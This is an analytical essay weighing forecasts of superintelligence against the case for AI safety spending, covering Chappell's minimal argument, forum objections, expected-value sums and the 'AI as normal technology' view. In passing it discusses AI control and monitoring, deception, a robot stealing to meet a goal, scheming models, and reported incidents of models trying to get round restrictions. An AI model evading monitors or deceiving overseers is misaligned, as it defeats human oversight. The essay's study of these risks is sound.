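Funders, companies and governments have acted on forecasts that could be wrong by decades. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, by the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), tries to make the case for safety work with as little forecasting as possible. Chappell argues that people will develop superintelligence eventually, because nothing in principle rules it out, and that we can't be confident it is more than ten years away. A reasonable person should therefore think there is at least a 1% chance of it within five years. He adds that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long, and that even without a sudden jump in capability, people might gradually lose control of their future. He concludes that a 1% chance of building something we might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions.

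He leaves open which precautions, because he is addressing people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all.

### Objections to the minimal argument

Chappell posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked readers who disagreed to say which premise they reject. The most detailed answer there came from an AI researcher writing as fergusq, who argued that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1% unless there is evidence to raise it. In fergusq's view, progress in today's language models is not such evidence, because the models can't work out what they are unable to do and then learn it efficiently.

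Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in some decades than in others, and especially likely in one when AI has surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think superintelligence could come soon. fergusq answered with an example from 1843, when Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do. Computing must have seemed to be advancing very fast, yet the first general-purpose electronic computer was a century away. Chappell thought Lovelace should still have allowed a small chance of rapid progress, even if she was 99% sure of hitting an obstacle. fergusq accepted this, but held that a claim as extreme as superintelligence needs far better evidence.

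David Mathers, who works on AI forecasting, supposed that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within a hundred years. Split evenly, that gives 2.5% for each decade. He divided this by five to be cautious and still thought the resulting 0.5% was worth worrying about.

This exchange took place in January 2026. Later that year, AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems, which makes it much harder to argue that progress in current models is no evidence at all. An essential ingredient may still be missing, but 0.5% now looks too low.

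fergusq had two further objections, which would apply even if the chance were 1%. AI risk is no longer neglected, and nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. The first is partly right, because the more money a field has, the less each additional dollar achieves. The second is a strong form of the objection that it is too early. Researchers can now study real misbehaviour in frontier models, so it is weaker than it was, but nobody knows how much of what they learn will apply to later systems.

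### Which number matters most?

The expected benefit of a safety programme is, as before, *p* × *q* × *r* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of dangerous capability within the decade, *q* is the chance that it leads to disaster without the work, *r* is the share of that risk the work removes, and *L* is the number of people the disaster would kill. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion, *p* is 10%, *q* is 5%, *r* is 1%, and *L* is about 800 million, a tenth of humanity. The programme then saves 40,000 lives on average, at $250,000 each.

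Halving any one of the four numbers halves the result to 20,000 lives, and dividing any one by ten cuts it to 4,000. The conclusion therefore depends most on whichever number could be furthest from the truth.

Some of the higher values below come from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives his own estimates. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2034. If companies made only as much safety effort as ordinary business incentives encourage, he thinks there is a 50% chance that the first AIs too powerful to stop would want to eliminate humanity. With the effort companies make now, he puts the chance at 20%, so by his estimates the additional effort removes 60% of the risk.

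| Number changed | Starting value | Low value | Lives saved | High value | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, dangerous capability | 10% | 0.5% | 2,000 | 50% | 200,000 |
| *q*, disaster without the work | 5% | 1% | 8,000 | 50% | 400,000 |
| *r*, share of risk removed | 1% | 0 or below | None, or lives lost | 60% | 2.4 million |
| *L*, deaths in the disaster | 800 million | 1 million | 50 | 8 billion | 400,000 |

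The case therefore depends most on *r*, the only one of the four that could be negative, for instance if safety research speeds up the race to build dangerous systems. It is also hard to estimate. Alexander says he probably doesn't understand the main safety techniques well enough to have grasped their flaws.

A government and a donor can agree on every forecast and still reach opposite conclusions about the programme. American regulators commonly value a life saved at a little over $10 million. By that standard the $10 billion programme has to save about 1,000 lives, which it would do even if *p* were only 0.25%. But the charities that effective altruists favour can save a life for roughly $5,000. To match them the programme would have to save two million people, and it would fall far short even if dangerous AI were certain to arrive. Mathers thinks society should spend something on the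 risk, but isn't sure that effective altruists should, and gives his own money to animal welfare.

A mistaken forecast also changes *r*, because having more time makes it less urgent to start now. If the median wait for dangerous AI is 20 years instead of four, the chance that it arrives within ten years falls from 82% to 29%, and the benefit of starting a five-year project now instead of in three years halves. Together these changes cut the expected benefit almost sixfold, which would raise the programme's cost per life saved from $250,000 to about $1.5 million, still well within the regulators' limit.

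### When the sum becomes an appeal to tiny probabilities

Expected-value calculations can justify almost anything if the stakes are large enough. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. A large enough promised reward makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet, however little you believe the stranger.

With the starting values above, the programme has a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing the disaster. That is small but not absurdly so, and seat belts save the lives of a similar share of Americans each year.

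Vasco Grilo, another commenter, guesses that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years is 1 in 10 million. A programme that removed 1% of that risk would have a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction and would save eight lives on average, at over $1 billion each. It would pass the regulators' test only if one also counted about a trillion future people. The argument is then an appeal to tiny probabilities, because the number of future people one chooses to count determines the answer and no realistic evidence about AI could change it. Grilo supports some precautions but doesn't consider additional ones urgent.

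Very small probabilities are also hard to prove wrong. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in the same thread that if AGI doesn't arrive in the next decade, someone who gave it a 2% chance and someone who gave it a 1 in 50,000 chance can both say they were right, because both thought that outcome was at least 98% likely. Forecasts of 10% to 20% are easier to check because they depend on trends that people can measure every few months. The minimal argument is therefore more convincing with the forecasts cautious experts give than with the 1% it requires.

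### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think nobody should base policy on such sums. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out the best-known alternative view. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of earlier ones, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules. There is no record of events similar to an AI catastrophe and no precise model of one, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider the probabilities only personal judgements, which often differ by a factor of ten or more.

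"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. It also accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. Its disagreement with people who expect superintelligence is about what happens after a capability exists.

#### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing AI methods from developing useful products, deciding to use them, and reorganising work around them. Each step has its own speed limit. Factories were slow to gain from electricity, for example, because owners first had to redesign their buildings, production lines and jobs around it.

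Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help catch sepsis before the doctor does. Even where adoption looks fast, people may use AI for little of their work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

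#### Control without perfect alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think that an AI's power to change its surroundings is what matters, and that people can limit this power however capable the AI becomes. They borrow methods from other kinds of engineering, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, stopping it automatically when a measurement passes a safe limit, and making its changes reversible. Simpler and more reliable systems can also monitor more capable ones. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

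They also doubt that AI will far surpass people who have good tools. They predict that it won't meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments may never settle the persuasion prediction, because the essay discounts tests in which people give up only small sums.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. It compares the risk to an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled out an impact. It argues that a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but that its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted a similar system with something important. It treats deception by AI as an engineering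 problem, which developers can address by inspecting a model's internal workings and using other AI systems to catch it.

#### Resilience instead of restriction

If the future is this uncertain, governments should prefer policies that help in most versions of it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. Their examples include research on how criminals actually use AI, early-warning systems, mandatory accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. They call these policies "no regret" because such measures would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives.

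They oppose most attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands because such limits concentrate power, leave society unprepared if a model leaks, and are hard to enforce when the methods are widely known. They favour open models and several competing regulators, but acknowledge that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to reverse them.

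#### What Narayanan and Kapoor added in 2026

In May, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* addressed a gap in the original argument. Slow adoption protects workers but not victims of crime, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore judge the risk of misuse by whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Automated tools that find software flaws at superhuman scale have existed for years, and although they were freely available to criminals, they became core tools for defence.

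They still expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Restricting a model might help, but they think others would catch up within a few months. They would use that time to help poorly protected organisations find and fix flaws, and to improve checks on orders for synthetic biological material. They concede that the American government is bad at this kind of patient work, which makes bans and emergency orders tempting.

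Narayanan limited the claim more clearly in his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He also reported that over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Two agents can both score 70%, but one that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks is useful for those tasks, while one that may fail on any task 30% of the time is much harder to use without supervision.

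### Replies, and the evidence of 2026

Slow adoption is reassuring only if AI has to be widely used before it becomes dangerous. In Alexander's median forecast, AI surpasses the top human geniuses in most fields four years after it becomes able to do 90% of knowledge jobs, but takes ten years to actually do half of them. AI companies would then have superhuman systems while most offices were still adapting to less capable ones. He also thinks AI could speed up its own adoption by doing the technical work of installing itself and training staff.

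The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims. It denies, for example, that control without alignment is enough, and that governments can give a risk low priority because it is speculative. The latter objection seems right. A risk that might turn out to be zero can still be worth insuring against, as the asteroid was until astronomers ruled out a collision. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander's arguments mostly don't address theirs. They say the main limits on AI lie outside it, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Clinical trials, for example, often take 10 to 15 years, regardless of the inventor's skill.

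Ordinary economic figures don't yet favour either side, because even most people who expect AGI soon predicted little effect on employment by now. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he agrees with them about jobs, since American unemployment was below 5% and growth was average, but he is far more worried than they are about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

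The mathematics results count against part of Narayanan's keynote. In July he said language models seemed nowhere near the flashes of insight behind great discoveries, except perhaps in narrow areas. Two months later OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. But he had also said that AI does best where people can check the answer, and in mathematics they can. The results are little evidence of how quickly a hospital or a law firm can change.

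The incidents with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's agents weaken the essay's claim that unsafe systems would fail early tests and never be given important work. Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour, for example, appeared only after its safety review. Yet the damage so far has been small, and monitoring caught many of the attempts to get round restrictions. This is roughly what one would expect if people can control AI from outside, but it is weaker evidence about future systems that are better at avoiding the monitors.

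Recursive self-improvement is the most important test, because the 2025 guide says its framework is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast points in that direction, but people still direct the research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models have come out since. If agents begin to answer such questions well, the guide's condition for doubting its framework will be nearly met.

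### Do the companies benefit from the forecasts?

A company that says it will soon build something immensely powerful attracts investors, even when it adds that the technology may be dangerous. fergusq thinks OpenAI has to say AGI is close, whatever its managers believe, because it could otherwise go bankrupt, and that Google and Microsoft would risk a fall in their share prices if they said AGI was far off.

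Mathers agreed that companies have a reason to exaggerate, but thought their statements were still some evidence, because investors lose money if the promises are empty and people eventually stop believing a company that promises too much. fergusq replied that bubbles are common, and that in his experience many people who invest in AI don't understand it. The fall in AI share prices in late 2026 shows that investors change their minds, but not which investors were right.

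The simplest way to deal with the conflict of interest is to ignore everything the companies say about themselves. That removes the staff polls at Anthropic, the published loss curves and much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Very short timelines lose much of their support as a result, but METR's time horizons, the British government's tests of safeguards, the mathematical proofs and LEAP's forecasts remain. The 10% used for *p* above is no higher than cautious outside experts suggest, so the basic case doesn't depend on trusting the companies. The conflict of interest is a better reason to doubt the remedies they propose, including those that require safety research to happen at a company like theirs.

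### Do future risks crowd out present harms?

Another objection is that talk of superintelligence distracts governments from harm that AI does today. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described AI as a mostly incremental step in the decades-long growth of the role of mathematics and data in modern life. It added that people had done much of the work in discoveries supposedly made by AI. That description was fair in 2023, but it no longer fits mathematics.

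Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of the objection that holds even if AI is powerful. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, the most important risks are entrenched discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, inequality, mass surveillance and damage to the free press. These arise when people and organisations use AI for their own ends, so an AI that perfectly obeys its users wouldn't prevent them.

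Legislators have limited time, so working on rules for superintelligence leaves less time for rules on surveillance, but much of the work is the same. An agency that can audit a frontier model for hidden goals will have staff who can also audit a hiring system for discrimination, and a duty to report accidents covers both kinds of harm. The main conflict is over policies that put AI under the control of a few companies or a government office. These might make a dangerous system easier to contain, but they would also increase the concentration of power that critics fear. Better forecasts would help legislators decide whether to adopt such policies, because power would become more concentrated immediately, while the policies wouldeliver their safety benefit only if a dangerous system arrived.

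### What pays off if progress is slow?

In 2023, Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard AI safety might turn out to be. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are mostly enough, and the main dangers are misuse, the effects of automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can reliably control a system more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic aims most of its research at the intermediate scenario, where it expects the work to make the most difference.

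The speed of progress is a separate matter, since safety could be easy in a fast world or hopeless in a slow one. But speed largely determines which work is worth paying for now:

| Safety work | If progress is slow | If progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software flaws, screening biological orders, reporting accidents | Useful in every scenario, since criminals already use AI | Useful in every scenario, and more urgent |
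| Better training methods | Useful, though companies would do much of it anyway | Useful unless the methods fail on stronger models |
| Tests and monitoring | Useful, though researchers must keep replacing the tests | Useful, and may show which scenario is true |
| A full explanation of how neural networks work | Most useful here, because there is time to finish | Probably too late |
| Ways to get honest safety research from an AI that may be scheming | Little use for years | Very useful in the intermediate scenario |
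| Waiting periods and limits on training | Mostly a cost | Essential in the pessimistic scenario |

Only the last two rows depend heavily on short timelines. Suppose some work brings the same benefit at either speed, while other work helps only if progress is fast. If fast progress has a 50% chance, the second kind must be twice as valuable as the first in the fast world to be an equally good choice. At 10% it must be ten times as valuable, and at 1% a hundred times. A mistaken forecast is therefore more likely to lead funders to the wrong safety work than to make all safety work a waste.

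Slow progress wouldn't necessarily reveal how hard safety is. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so a decade of slow progress and well-behaved models would be only limited reassurance. This is a reason to develop the means to slow AI down even if nobody uses them soon. A waiting period delays every model a company makes, whereas ways of measuring progress and checking that companies keep an agreement would cost comparatively little, even if the forecasts are wrong and the tools go unused. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for those tools, which would take too long to build from nothing if the forecasts are right.
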